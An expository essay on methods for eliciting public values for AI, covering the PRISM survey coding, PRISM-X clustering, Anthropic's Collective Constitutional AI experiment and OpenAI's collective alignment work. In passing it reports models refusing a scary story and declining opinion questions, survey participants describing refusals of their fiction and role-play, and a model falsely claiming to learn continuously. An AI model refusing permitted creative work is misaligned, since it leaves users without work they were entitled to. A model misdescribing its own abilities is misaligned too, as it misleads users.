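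The best evidence that the fixed list was incomplete is that 339 people raised politeness in their written answers and 229 raised human-like behaviour, neither of which is covered by the eight attributes. The survey also offered a box for "other" attributes beside the sliders, and 332 people (22% of the sample) used it. The box therefore worked better than the "other" option in Schuman and Scott's experiment on national problems, perhaps because people could add an attribute without giving up one on the list.

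### What people asked for and what they rejected

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale scored every answer on 51 codes. An answer got 1 if it asked for a value, −1 if it asked for the opposite, and 0 if its mention of the value was mixed or unclear. They left the code blank if the answer did not address the value. The table shows some of the most frequent codes and the most disputed ones.

| Code | For | Mixed | Against |
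|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Helpful Friendship Love | 348 | 8 | 6 |
| Utility | 334 | 0 | 0 |
| Polite | 331 | 4 | 4 |
| National Security Family (safety) | 319 | 10 | 0 |
| Customisation | 183 | 3 | 17 |
| Human Likeness | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Social Order (guardrails) | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Influential (taking sides) | 12 | 5 | 265 |

Truthfulness was the only value that at least a quarter of participants requested. A developer who built a model around the five most requested values would be serving many people who had asked for none of the four besides truthfulness.

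To find the disputed values, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale divide the number of mentions on the smaller side by the total number of mentions, so an even split scores 0.5. Human-likeness scores 0.33 (76/229). Guardrails, the restrictions that make a model refuse or soften some answers, score 0.23 (38/162). Spiritual life has the highest score, 0.5, but only two people mentioned it, so the measure is useful only when a value has a reasonable number of mentions.

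Truthfulness scores 0, although people mean different things by it, because the formula detects disagreement only when one person requests what another rejects.

### Rival meanings of truth

Most of the 729 people didn't explain what they meant by truth, but those who did would want different things from an AI. If regulators considered a food additive safe and a few researchers considered it harmful, participants who wanted to hear from all sides would want the AI to present both positions and leave the conclusion to the user. Those who trusted reliable publications or expert consensus would want it to report and cite the regulators' conclusion. A smaller group, who referred to science, peer review or fact-checking, would want it to examine the studies, whoever published them. People who asked for unpopular knowledge might want it to give the dissenting researchers prominence, in case officials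 had ignored them.

These ideas do not always conflict, because a long answer could do a bit of each. They do conflict over how much weight each side should get. One participant wrote that it is imperative for "multiple worldviews" to appear "with equal weight", while another preferred facts that groups of experts agree on. No answer can satisfy both when nearly all the experts are on one side.

The participants were describing how an AI should behave, and "defer to experts" and "don't defer to experts" are different concepts of good behaviour. Philosophically, the participants may well share one concept of truth, a match with reality, and disagree only about how to find it. Ana and Ben, for example, could agree on what makes a statement true and still distrust each other's sources.

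Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked the facts in 50 randomly chosen PRISM conversations. In one, a user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines, received correct replies and considered them propaganda. This user would rate accurate replies poorly, even if the user had asked for a truthful model in the survey. Users also missed mistakes. Of the 12 conversations in which models made factual claims, nine contained at least one error, and in two cases the user chose the answer with the most errors.

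Requests for a model without bias raise a similar problem. Many participants wanted it to be "neutral" or "objective", but those who named the bias they feared named opposing ones. One rejected a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and another a "woke/liberal" one. They may well share a concept of neutrality, but they disagree about where the neutral position lies, so each might find the other's ideal model biased.

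Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale illustrate the meanings of truth with quotations but describe how common each one is only in words such as "some" and "a smaller group", so readers can't tell whether 20 people or 200 hold each view. They could have counted these people by splitting the "Truthful" code into four, one for each meaning, and adding a fifth for the majority, whose answers are too short to classify.

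### Human-like behaviour, guardrails and conditions

Of the 229 people who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it, 33% rejected it and 10% were undecided or unclear. Supporters asked for natural conversation, humour and emotional support. Some wanted the model to show feeling even though they knew it would be an act. One wrote that "a false compassion would go a long way". Opponents wanted the model to keep its distance, found human-like machines "very creepy" or feared that they would replace human relationships.

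The size of the majority depends on the coding. According to Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, the most common request under this code was for a model that is friendly, warm or kind, or that doesn't sound like a robot. Most opponents objected to a machine that sounds like a person. Someone could easily want a kind model that never pretends to be human, and would then belong on both sides of the count. Separate codes for warmth and for imitating a person would probably show wider support for warmth.

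Of the 162 people who mentioned guardrails, 65% were in favour, 23% against and 11% mixed. Those with mixed views gave some of the most specific answers. They reported that models had flagged their fiction as harmful, or suggested replacing refusals with warnings so that adults could decide for themselves. One person wanted to rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent, and described their frustration when the model would not play the parent. Critics of guardrails complained of "watered down" answers and censorship, and some wanted the truth even if it hurt.

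Many participants attached conditions to their requests. One wrote that a model "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". Another ruled out abusive language unless a user explicitly asks for it. Other instructions, such as never refusing to discuss a topic, allowed no exceptions. People often wanted stricter behaviour when children might be present.

The coding scale can't record these conditions. A person who rejects human-like speech by default but accepts it on request must be scored either −1, which omits the exception, or 0, which is also the score for someone who is undecided.

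Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that the usual training data, in which raters choose between two responses, cannot capture such conditions either. This is true of a single choice. If a rater prefers a plain reply to a chatty one, the choice doesn't show what the same rater would want after asking for a chat. The argument is weaker over many conversations, because some users do ask for a chat, and a model could probably learn "unless requested" from their choices. It would have more trouble with a condition that never appears in the conversation, such as the user's age.

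### A codebook that began as a questionnaire

Forty-nine of the 51 codes began as survey items, which is unusual for a study of open answers. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) designed them in *ValueCompass*. Each item began "To what extent do you agree or disagree that AI should…" and ended with a phrase such as "forgive others and let go of grudges". Respondents chose from five levels of agreement or marked the item as irrelevant.

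Most of the items come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which lists 58 things that people in many cultures treat as guiding principles. To find values that the theory lacked, Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise the values in 518 papers on AI alignment, checked the summaries by hand, and kept 11 new ones, including truthfulness, utility and customisation. They worried that asking about all 69 values would tire respondents, so they merged similar ones until 49 items remained.

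Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale considered several other frameworks, mainly scales for how human-like a machine seems, and found them too narrow. They chose this one because it covered more of what participants had written and because researchers had used Schwartz's theory successfully across cultures.

Schwartz's theory describes what people want from their own lives, and much of it did not fit what they want from AI. Nine codes received no mentions, among them forgiveness, a sense of belonging and the beauty of the world. The ten items that Shen and colleagues derived from AI papers and the two codes that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale added for human-likeness and relationships make up less than a quarter of the codebook but account for half of all positive mentions (2,090 of 4,161).

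An unused code does little harm, but one that is too broad can do more, and some codes became too broad when values were merged. Shen and colleagues had combined helpfulness, true friendship and mature love in a single item about providing support for others, so that survey respondents wouldn't have to answer too many questions. The merged category was kept for PRISM, even though coding existing text adds no questions for respondents. There it covers people who simply wanted a helpful assistant, people who wanted a "virtual friend" and a few who wanted the AI to be loving.

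Requests for AI safety fell under the code "National Security Family". Its definition, to "keep people free from danger or threat", fits them reasonably well, though the name looks absurd. The problem is again that the code combines different kinds of request. It includes warnings before violent or sexual content, which protect the user, and requests not to help terrorists, which protect other people. It also includes five people who cited Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and others who wanted AI to put human safety first.

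The codebook also puts support for safety and opposition to it under different headings. Support for safety in general went under "National Security Family", which has 319 mentions in favour and none against. Opposition to safety restrictions went under "Social Order", where it amounts to 23% of mentions. Anyone who read only the safety row of the results would therefore conclude that nobody in the sample objected to safety. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale observe that people who supported guardrails mostly gave the same reasons as people who asked for safety.

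Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale adapted the definitions to their material. "Influential" had meant that an AI should influence and inspire others, and they broadened it to cover bias and taking sides. They narrowed "Social Order" to guardrails and extended the code for enjoying life to include humour. These changes made the codes fit the answers better but reduced the advantage of using an established framework, because a count of "Social Order" in PRISM no longer measures the same thing as an answer to the original item.

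### How often two readers chose the same code

One researcher read all 1,500 answers and coded them. A second coded a 10% sample independently, and a language model coded everything. To compare them, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The average kappa across codes, with more weight on frequent codes, was 0.49 between the two humans and 0.55 between human and model on the same sample. Over the full dataset, it was 0.51 between the first researcher and the model. Researchers usually call this level of agreement moderate.

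If two coders each applied "Truthful" to 49 of 100 answers, they would agree on about 50 of the 100 by chance (0.49² + 0.51²). With a kappa of 0.49, they would agree on about 75. They would both apply the code to the same 36 answers, and each would pick 13 that the other didn't. The overlap is smaller for rare codes. If each coder applied a code to 5 of 100 answers, with the same kappa they would share only two or three. The actual kappa for each code will differ from the average, so these numbers are only a guide.

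Disagreement on this scale matters most for the middle of the ranking, where six codes lie between 18% and 23% and another coder could easily order them differently. Truthfulness is more secure in first place because it is more than 25 percentage points ahead of every other code. The two humans differed mainly over "Helpful Friendship Love" and "Customisation", which each interpreted differently but consistently. They had not developed the codebook together, and discussing it first would probably have helped. The model assigned codes more freely than the human did, but nine of its ten most frequent codes were also in the human's top ten.

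The first researcher had seen the model's results before she finished the final round of coding, and she thinks this made her more alert to requests for obedience. The slightly higher agreement with the model is therefore not evidence that it codes better than a person. Agreement between the two human coders is a better test because the second coder never saw the model's results.

The first researcher also published a statement about her own position, in which she describes a distrust of universalist claims and says she had never coded open-ended text before. A coder with such views may be quicker to notice several meanings of truth where another would see one. The quotations are a good safeguard, since anyone can check that an answer about expert consensus differs from one about unpopular knowledge. Readers can't verify the counts this way, because the counts depend on many small coding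 decisions that readers can't see.

### Letting a machine build the categories

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale first tried to build a codebook from the answers instead of using a ready-made one. They showed a language model the answers one after another and gave it tools to create and revise codes. The early codes were useful and coherent, but as the number of answers grew, the codes became too broad or began to duplicate each other, and the model rarely corrected them.

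They suggest a possible link with model collapse, in which models get worse after training on text written by models. The comparison is loose, because the coding model was not being trained. A simpler explanation is that once a codebook contains a very broad code, such as "good answers", nearly every later answer fits it and nothing prompts the model to split it. A human coder can do the same, but usually returns to the early answers and starts again. Other teams have had more success by having people supervise the process or by grouping answers with similar meanings.

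*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took the second approach. The study brought back 530 PRISM participants in September 2025, mainly to test personalised models. An appendix analyses their constitutions, including both the original 2023 texts and the versions they had the chance to edit two years later. The clusters therefore come from the same kind of text that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale coded, not from the conversations, and cover about a third of the people.

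First, GPT-5.4 extracted short topic words from each text, such as "honest" or "unbiased", with instructions to keep the participant's wording and not to merge synonyms. A smaller language model then converted each topic into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that topics with similar meanings lay close together. Finally, k-means, a standard clustering procedure, divided the topics into 20 groups, and GPT-5.4 named and described each group. Because GPT-5.4 processed each text separately and k-means grouped all the topics at once, the categories could not degrade as the coding progressed.

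In a second analysis, GPT-5.4 turned each text into contrasts, such as "warm, empathetic, human-like" against "cold, robotic, impersonal". The same procedure sorted the contrasts into six groups. The table compares where some common requests ended up.

| Request | The 51 codes | The 20 clusters | The six contrasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| State facts | Truthful | Fact-based and true information; Factual truthfulness; General correctness and relevance | Factual honesty and reliability |
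| Don't take sides | Influential (scored −1) | Bias and impartiality | Neutrality and partisanship |
| Be warm or human-like | Helpful Friendship Love; Human Likeness | Polite and respectful demeanor; Human-likeness and AI identity | Human warmth and personability |
| Avoid harm | National Security Family; Social Order | Harm prevention and safety warnings | Content restriction and safety filtering |

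Requests for truth fall into at least four of the 20 clusters, counting one about citing good sources, but into only one of the six contrasts. Both analyses used the same answers. With k-means, the researcher chooses the number of clusters in advance, and that choice strongly affects how many kinds of requests for truth the analysis finds.

More clusters do not necessarily capture more of the distinctions that matter. GPT-5.4 describes one cluster as about "factuality itself" and another as about the truth of the content, which sounds like a difference between people who wrote "facts" and those who wrote "true". The cluster for sources is more useful, since it separates participants who trust citations from those who only asked for accuracy. No cluster represents people who want unpopular knowledge. Ben's whole point was the connection between truth and censorship, but his request might have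 been split into a word about each.

On other subjects the clusters improve on the codebook. They separate politeness from whether an AI should seem human, two things that the codebook's "Human Likeness" partly combines. The six contrasts put demands for safety and demands for uncensored answers at opposite ends of one scale, which shows a dispute over safety that the codebook doesn't show.

The two approaches also produce very different counts. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that 12% of participants asked for customisation. In Kirk and colleagues' analysis, "personalized guidance" was a theme for 42% of the returning participants in 2023. The samples differ, but the definitions probably explain most of the gap, because the "personalized guidance" cluster also includes requests for a knowledgeable and helpful assistant. Both figures come from answers to the same question, and a company that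 wanted to know whether people want personalised AI could cite either.

Kirk and colleagues used the clusters mainly to look for change over time. Only personalised guidance grew significantly, to 50% in 2025. They also showed people their old answers, and 92% agreed that the text still represented their preferences, although 47% edited it when invited to. That agreement is some evidence that the written answers didn't just reflect that week's news. It is weaker evidence that the answers were complete, because people can agree with everything they wrote and still have left out something important.

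### Who wrote the answers

The participants were born in 75 countries, but most of those countries were the birthplace of very few of them. The United States and the United Kingdom account for 630 of the 1,500 participants, partly because the researchers recruited larger samples there to match each country's census by age, gender and ethnicity. Of the 118 people born in Africa, 91 were born in South Africa. Asia outside the Middle East has more than half of the world's population, but only 60 participants (4%) were born there. About 65% of the sample described themselves as white.

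This limits what the study can show about culture. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale did find some large differences between groups. With other characteristics held constant, Latin Americans were 13 percentage points less likely to ask for truthfulness, and people from German-speaking Europe were over 20 points more likely to ask for prudence, meaning careful and critical thinking. Men were 12 points less likely to ask for friendliness and support. The researchers had no hypotheses in advance and tested many combinations, so they present these results as ideas for further study.

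They also warn that such gaps might disappear under direct questioning. PRISM allows a partial check, because the same Latin Americans also used sliders to rate the importance of factuality. Scores that match everyone else's would suggest that the gap in the text reflects what came to mind first, while scores that are also lower would point more towards a difference in priorities.

The answers are also short, averaging 40 words, and the median participant finished the survey of about 20 questions in 13 minutes. Nobody followed up to ask what people meant by "factual".

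All participants wrote in English, the first language of 59% of them. The others, like the Indian and Nigerian respondents in Google's survey on culture, had to put their concepts into English before any coder saw them, so PRISM could not have detected a difference like the one between "immoral" and *bu daode*.

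## How Collective Constitutional AI turned public statements into training rules

In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran an experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works on public input into AI. They asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the winning rules. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) write that they believe this was the first language model trained on principles collected from the public.

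The experiment builds on Constitutional AI. In PRISM a constitution was one person's paragraph, but here it is a single list of principles for everybody, such as "Choose the response that is most friendly". During training, a grader model compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices replace the human ratings used in ordinary preference tuning, so changing the list changes the model without anyone having to rate thousands of responses.

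| Step | What was left |
|---|---|
| Recruiting | 1,002 US adults |
| Writing | 1,127 statements |
| Moderating | 275 statements |
| Selecting by votes | 95 distinct ideas |
| Merging and rewording | 75 principles |

### From 1,127 statements to 275

The sample resembled the US adult population in age, gender, income and geography, though the recruitment company's tools could not balance it by race. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because participants in the pilots had often written off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues defend this filter with a 2023 poll in which 58% of Americans knew of ChatGPT. But knowing of ChatGPT is a much lower bar than both reading about AI and discussing it, so the filter probably excluded more people than the poll suggests.

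Participants used Polis, an open-source website that Taiwan's government has used to consult people on issues such as the regulation of Uber. People submit short statements in their own words and vote on other people's statements one at a time (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, *Polis*, 2021). They can choose "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure".

Participants in this experiment had to cast 30 votes before they could write a statement. The rule reduced duplicates and nonsense, but it also made everyone read up to 30 examples of a good answer first. Schuman and Scott's experiment on national problems showed that a list can strongly steer people's answers, even when they are free to ignore it. The statements are in people's own words, but they are weaker evidence of what people would have thought of unprompted than PRISM's texts are.

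The first voters needed something to vote on, so the researchers wrote 21 "seed statements", seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. The published lists show that nine of the 21 seeds reappear almost word for word in the public's constitution, alone or merged with similar statements, and five of the nine came from the company's principles. This casts doubt on Huang and colleagues' view that the seeds probably made no material difference because mainly the early voters would have seen them. Participants voted for these nine seeds, which is evidence that they agreed with them, but not that the public would have raised the same ideas unprompted. The researchers had tagged eight seeds as potentially controversial, and none of these appear in the public's constitution in recognisable wording.

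CIP alone moderated the submissions, using criteria set in advance. It removed about three-quarters of the statements for being hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, badly phrased or technically infeasible. Huang and colleagues don't report how many were removed for each reason, so it is unclear how many were spam and how many expressed somebody's view.

Some of the statements CIP removed clearly expressed a view. It cut "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not report anything, but the statement also expressed a view about where an AI's loyalty should lie when a user breaks the law. Rewriting it to cover what the model should tell such a user could have kept part of that view. CIP did rewrite other statements, for example turning "Never sexually harass" into a full sentence about users. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic's own account of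 the project, the team concedes that reasonable people could disagree with its moderation.

### How Polis finds opinion groups

Polis arranges the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agreement counts as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Participants voted on an average of 34 of the 275 statements, so about seven of every eight cells were empty. Polis fills an empty cell with the average vote on that statement.

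Polis then applies principal components analysis, which finds the directions along which people's votes differ most. The two strongest directions become the axes of a map on which people who vote alike sit close together. It next groups the participants with k-means clustering, the method *PRISM-X* used to group topics. Polis tries between two and five groups and keeps the number that separates people most cleanly, which was two in this experiment.

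The map shows how people voted but not why. Ana, who trusts experts, and Ben, who doesn't, would both agree that "The AI should tell the truth", so Polis could not separate them on that vote. It could separate them if another participant submitted a statement about trusting experts and both of them saw it. An open process like this can therefore detect a category difference only after someone has put it into a short statement and enough other people have voted on that statement.

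### Working out group-aware consensus

The researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus. Polis first estimates how much of each opinion group agrees with a statement:

estimated agreement = (1 + agree votes) / (2 + all votes)

The extra 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody has voted, and they matter little once many people have. The score is the product of the estimates for all the groups. With two groups:

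score = agreement in group A × agreement in group B

Suppose group A contains 80% of the participants and group B the other 20%, and both groups vote on two invented statements. The threshold in the experiment was 0.723.

| Statement | Group A | Group B | Overall agreement | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The AI should be brief" | 0.98 | 0.70 | 92% | 0.686 | excluded |
| "The AI should be formal" | 0.86 | 0.86 | 86% | 0.740 | included |

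Brevity has more supporters, but it loses because three in ten members of the smaller group do not back it. Even unanimous support in group A would only raise its score to 0.70. *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, says the formula is meant to let one small, united group block a statement that everyone else likes.

The protection extends only to minorities that the clustering has found. If a tenth of each group belongs to the same religion and rejects a statement that 96% of the other members accept, agreement is 0.864 in both groups and the score is 0.75. The statement then enters the constitution even though the entire religious minority rejects it. The score also depends on the number of groups. If Polis had found three groups, the score for the statement about formality would have included a third factor, and 86% agreement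 in that group too would have lowered it to 0.64.

In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) criticise Polis for relying on a single division of the participants. They propose dividing participants by their votes on each statement in turn, checking how much support a given statement has on both sides of each division, and averaging the results. If the religious minority in the example also voted distinctively on other statements, some of those divisions would separate its members from everyone else, and the average would reflect their opposition. In tests on real votes, they also found their measures much more robust to missing votes than the Polis method, which matters here because seven-eighths of the table is empty.

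They also point out that the score, which is the product of the groups' agreement rates, can rise when support becomes much less even. For example, 60 people might support a statement across two groups of 70 and 30. If 60% of each group supports it, the score is 0.36. If all 30 people in the small group support it but only 30 of the 70 in the large one do, the score is 0.43. (Remesh, another platform, uses the lowest agreement rate in any group instead.) This flaw probably did little harm in the Anthropic experiment, because a statement needed at least 72% agreement in both groups to pass.

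Chance was likely a bigger problem. Each statement received no more than about 139 votes on average, and a group with 20% of the participants would have cast about 28 of them. An agreement rate of 86% among 28 voters has a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points, so the statement about formality could easily have fallen on the other side of the threshold.

### What happens when people pass

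The formula divides agreements by all votes, including passes. A pass therefore lowers a statement's score exactly as much as a disagreement does.

Suppose someone proposes that an AI should respect "data sovereignty", meaning that a community should control the data about its members. In each group, 70% agree, 2% disagree and 28% pass, mostly because they don't know the term. The statement scores 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 and fails. The statement about formality succeeds, even though it would have seven times as many opponents if everyone who didn't agree with it disagreed. Leaving out the passes would raise the data sovereignty statement's score to about 0.95.

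Passes also affect how often Polis shows a statement, because one part of its formula multiplies the statement's priority by the square of the share of people who did not pass. For the data sovereignty statement, that share is 0.72, and its square is 0.52. Other things being equal, Polis would give it about half the priority of a statement that nobody passes on, so fewer people would have the chance to support it.

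Counting passes this way puts unfamiliar concepts at a disadvantage, even though open-ended elicitation is supposed to uncover them. A familiar word like "honest" does not have this problem. One can still defend the method, since a rule that a quarter of people don't understand has a weak claim to be the public's rule. The "Pass / Unsure" button also combines people who did not understand a statement with people who understood it but could not decide. Huang and colleagues did not analyse which statements people passed on, though they published the data so that others could.

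### Why the list stopped at 95 ideas

The researchers chose how many public statements to include by matching the number of ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, because the votes didn't determine a cutoff. They counted 95 distinct ideas in its 58 principles. They then split the public's statements into ideas too, and went down the ranking until they also had 95, which set the threshold at 0.723.

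The researchers did this because they knew that their training method worked with a document of that length and density, and they did not want to change the content and the format at once. It also made the two constitutions easier to compare. But the agreement a public statement needed then depended on the length of a company document. A statement with exactly 85% agreement in both groups would have scored 0.7225 and just missed the cutoff. The median statement scored 0.70, equivalent to about 84% agreement in each group, so more than half of the 275 statements failed, many of them presumably with wide support. Huang and colleagues mention the alternative of keeping every statement and using the scores as weights during training.

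Some statements failed because few people liked them, such as "AI should be an ordained minister" and "AI should have emotion". Others divided the two groups. Huang and colleagues give two conflicting examples, one that puts the common good before individual rights and another that puts personal responsibility and liberty before collective welfare. The researchers had written both themselves as seed statements.

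The final constitution requires the model both to encourage "the common good between humans" and to respect "human autonomy". Participants agreed on each value but disagreed about which should come first, and the selection method dropped every statement that ranked them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model, so it had to resolve conflicts between these two values without a ranking from the public.

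### Merging and rewording

The selected statements still overlapped a lot, so three researchers independently merged similar ones and settled their differences by discussion. They were coding free text without a codebook. They then rewrote each resulting statement as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that…". The lists that Huang and colleagues published show that some content was lost in the process.

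| A participant's statement | Final principle | What disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| "only use factual, verifiable information" | "most grounded in facts" and as accurate as possible | Being able to check the facts |
| "show concern for all but not try to inject its opinion" | "most closely adheres to facts rather than opinion" | Concern for all |
| balanced information on "both sides of the political spectrum" | "reflects all sides of a situation" | The reference to politics |
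| "AI should never control humans" | "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans" | The absolute ban |

The loss of "verifiable" matters because the word expresses a particular idea of what makes an answer trustworthy, like those Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found in PRISM. Overall, though, the merging preserved more of these ideas than PRISM's single code for truthfulness did. The constitution has separate principles for presenting all sides, sticking to facts, admitting uncertainty and acknowledging "more than one correct answer". Ben and Ana could each find a principle they like, but the constitution has no rule for which principle takes priority when two conflict.

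Merging also changed how much each idea counts, because Huang and colleagues gave all principles equal weight. "Choose the response that is least scary," for example, counts as much as a principle about telling the truth. One of the researchers' seed statements opposed saying racist or sexist things, and participants added separate statements against encouraging racism and against discriminating by race or sexual preference. The researchers combined the three into one long principle that keeps all the ideas but counts once, because some people may have repeated an idea without having seen the earlier version. Anthropic says that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have represented majority opinion better, and that the team is unsure it made the right choice.

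The rewording turns rules into comparisons. A rule with "never" makes some responses unacceptable, while "least likely" only ranks two responses, so when both are bad the grader will prefer the less bad one. Participants had voted only on the original rules. The researchers considered avoiding the edits by asking the grader which response was most consistent with a participant's exact words, but decided against it because it departed from the style they knew would work.

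Small changes made when turning statements into rules can alter their effect, as two of the trained model's replies show. One principle favours the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". When the researchers asked the model whether it could learn new things, it answered that it was continuously learning and became smarter with more data, although a conversation did not teach it anything lasting. Whoever proposed the rule probably wanted an AI that improves, but choosing between responses can only train a model to sound as if it does. The model also refused to tell "a very scary story about death", which Huang and colleagues connect to the principle on scariness. A participant who did not want a frightening AI may not have objected to horror stories.

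### What the trained model did differently

The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) estimates that the two constitutions share roughly 50% of their concepts and values. The public's constitution contains more about objectivity and accessibility for disabled people, and describes good behaviour more often than bad.

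The overlap figure depends on coding too, because the researchers labelled each principle with one or two words and compared the labels. It also includes some ideas that originated with the company. Anthropic's first example of a shared principle, on human rights and discrimination, began as a seed statement that the researchers based on the company's constitution.

Some differences are more informative for the same reason. The company's list has four principles about not offending people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures. Participants could vote on a similar idea, which the researchers had supplied as a seed statement, but it got too little support to reach the threshold. All the voters were Americans, so the people the rule would mainly protect had no vote.

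The two models were about equally capable. On a test of general knowledge, the public's model answered 72.3% of questions correctly and the company's model 72.4%. On school mathematics, they scored 85.6% and 85.2%. Human raters found the two models equally helpful. On harmlessness, the company's model led by 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this lead only just statistically significant.

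The public's model was less biased on all nine social dimensions in the BBQ benchmark, including age, religion and race. BBQ uses questions that can't be answered from the available facts to test whether a model relies on stereotypes. The improvement was especially large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. Another possible explanation is that the impartiality principles made the model more likely to answer that it could not tell, which is the unbiased answer to such questions. Anthropic describes the overall difference as clear but small.

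The experiment may have understated the effect of the public's rules. Anthropic trained both models on the same prompts, which it had not designed with the new constitution in mind, and it calls this choice "likely a mistake". A model can learn little from a principle about disabled users, for example, if hardly any prompts involve disability. None of the tests directly measured whether the model followed its constitution. The evidence that it did consists of a few example replies to prompts that the researchers chose to bring out differences.

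### Why the public's model matched the public less well

The researchers also tested both models on OpinionQA, a benchmark that Santurkar and colleagues built from American opinion polls to score how closely a model's answers resemble those of different groups. The model trained on the public's rules scored 2 to 3 percentage points lower than the company's model for every political group, from very liberal to very conservative.

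Huang and colleagues attribute this to refusals. The public's model declined to answer more often, usually saying it preferred not to give subjective opinions, and a refusal does not resemble a typical human answer. It probably learned to do this from the principles on impartiality.

A model that declines to take sides therefore scores poorly even if everyone in the poll wants AI to stay out of politics. Many people seem to want that, including 265 of PRISM's 1,500 participants.

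The two methods disagree mainly because OpinionQA covers what people think about society, while the experiment collected their views on how a chatbot should behave. A fixed item such as "Should an AI give its own opinion on political questions?" could also have measured those views, so the result doesn't prove that open questions are better. It does show that a high score for distributional alignment can conflict with what the same population asks of an AI.

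Both models' answers were closer to liberals' answers than to conservatives'. The public's constitution did not measurably change this, and the refusals did not make the model politically balanced.

On factual controversies, the same principles made the model answer more directly. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, it answered no and cited the evidence, while the company's model answered that it had no view. On climate change, it gave no judgment of its own but reported the overwhelming scientific consensus. So training led the model to treat objectivity as deference to scientific evidence, although the votes had not specified what the word meant. Ana would be satisfied with that, but Ben might have voted for the same principle and meant that the AI should not repeat what experts say.

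### What happened to public input at Anthropic

CIP called the experiment a success and hoped that communities around the world would use similar methods to train models for their own needs. The direct effect on Anthropic's products seems to have been small. In 2024 the company added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. The principle addressed accessibility, which was among the clearest differences between the public's list and the company's.

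In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of separate principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind the behaviour it wants. The company believes that a model that understands these reasons will handle new situations better than one that follows rules mechanically. It sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but its announcement mentions no public vote or survey.

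The new format would also make the 2023 procedure harder to repeat. People can vote on a sentence in a few seconds, and a team can add the winning sentence to a list, but it is much less obvious how people would vote on a chain of reasoning. A document that explains how to weigh conflicting values could, however, record the public's views on those priorities, which the 2023 list left out, if anyone asked for them. Anthropic sets these priorities itself in its document, and generally puts safety first.

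### OpenAI's collective alignment exercise

OpenAI started from rules it had already written in its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave. In February 2025 it reported that it had been running pilot studies with about 1,000 people. *Collective alignment*, published that August, gives the results of an exercise in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, reviewed sensitive prompts with four possible responses each. They ranked the responses, explained their choices and rated criteria for a good answer, and they could also write their own criteria. Participants had to be able to read English but could write their explanations in their native language, which PRISM did not allow.

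To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had one of its models rank the same responses according to the document. The model and the participants agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the 80% is a little hard to interpret, because the model had learned from human preferences in earlier training and may have applied those instead of the document.

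Researchers and models then turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. In the Anthropic experiment, a formula selected the public's rules, while here OpenAI's staff made the final decision. They could weigh risks that a participant looking at one response would not see, such as large-scale political manipulation. But OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so nobody confirmed that they expressed what people had meant.

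*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that OpenAI released in January 2026, with about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. Some criteria were ready-made and others were written by participants. For each prompt, people rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could then add and rate their own. Hitzig and colleagues recognise that the ready-made criteria may have influenced what people added. No participant saw anyone else's criteria, so each participant-written criterion was rated only by its author.

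This format captures category differences better than general principles do, because people state what they want in a particular case. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Under one criterion in the dataset, the model should avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it. Under another, it should include Islamic context to explain why people accept the practice. The criteria differ on whether religion is a distraction from the economics or part of the explanation.

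The dataset has a full version, which keeps such conflicts and averages 15.4 criteria per prompt, and a core version. For the core version, a language model and human reviewers merged similar criteria and kept up to four highly rated ones that did not contradict one another. This removed the dispute about religion from the Senegal prompt, whose core criteria are a neutral tone, cited economic advantages, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies.

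Even the full version gives each response a single score. For each criterion it meets, a response earns the criterion's average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated that criterion. A criterion that one person writes and rates 9 is worth 9 points, while a ready-made criterion with an average rating of 5 from 16 people is worth 10, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. This is fairly generous to criteria with only one rater, since multiplying by the number of raters would have given the ready-made criterion 80 points. But a concept only one person thought of still needs twice the rating to count as much as one that 16 people were shown and rated.

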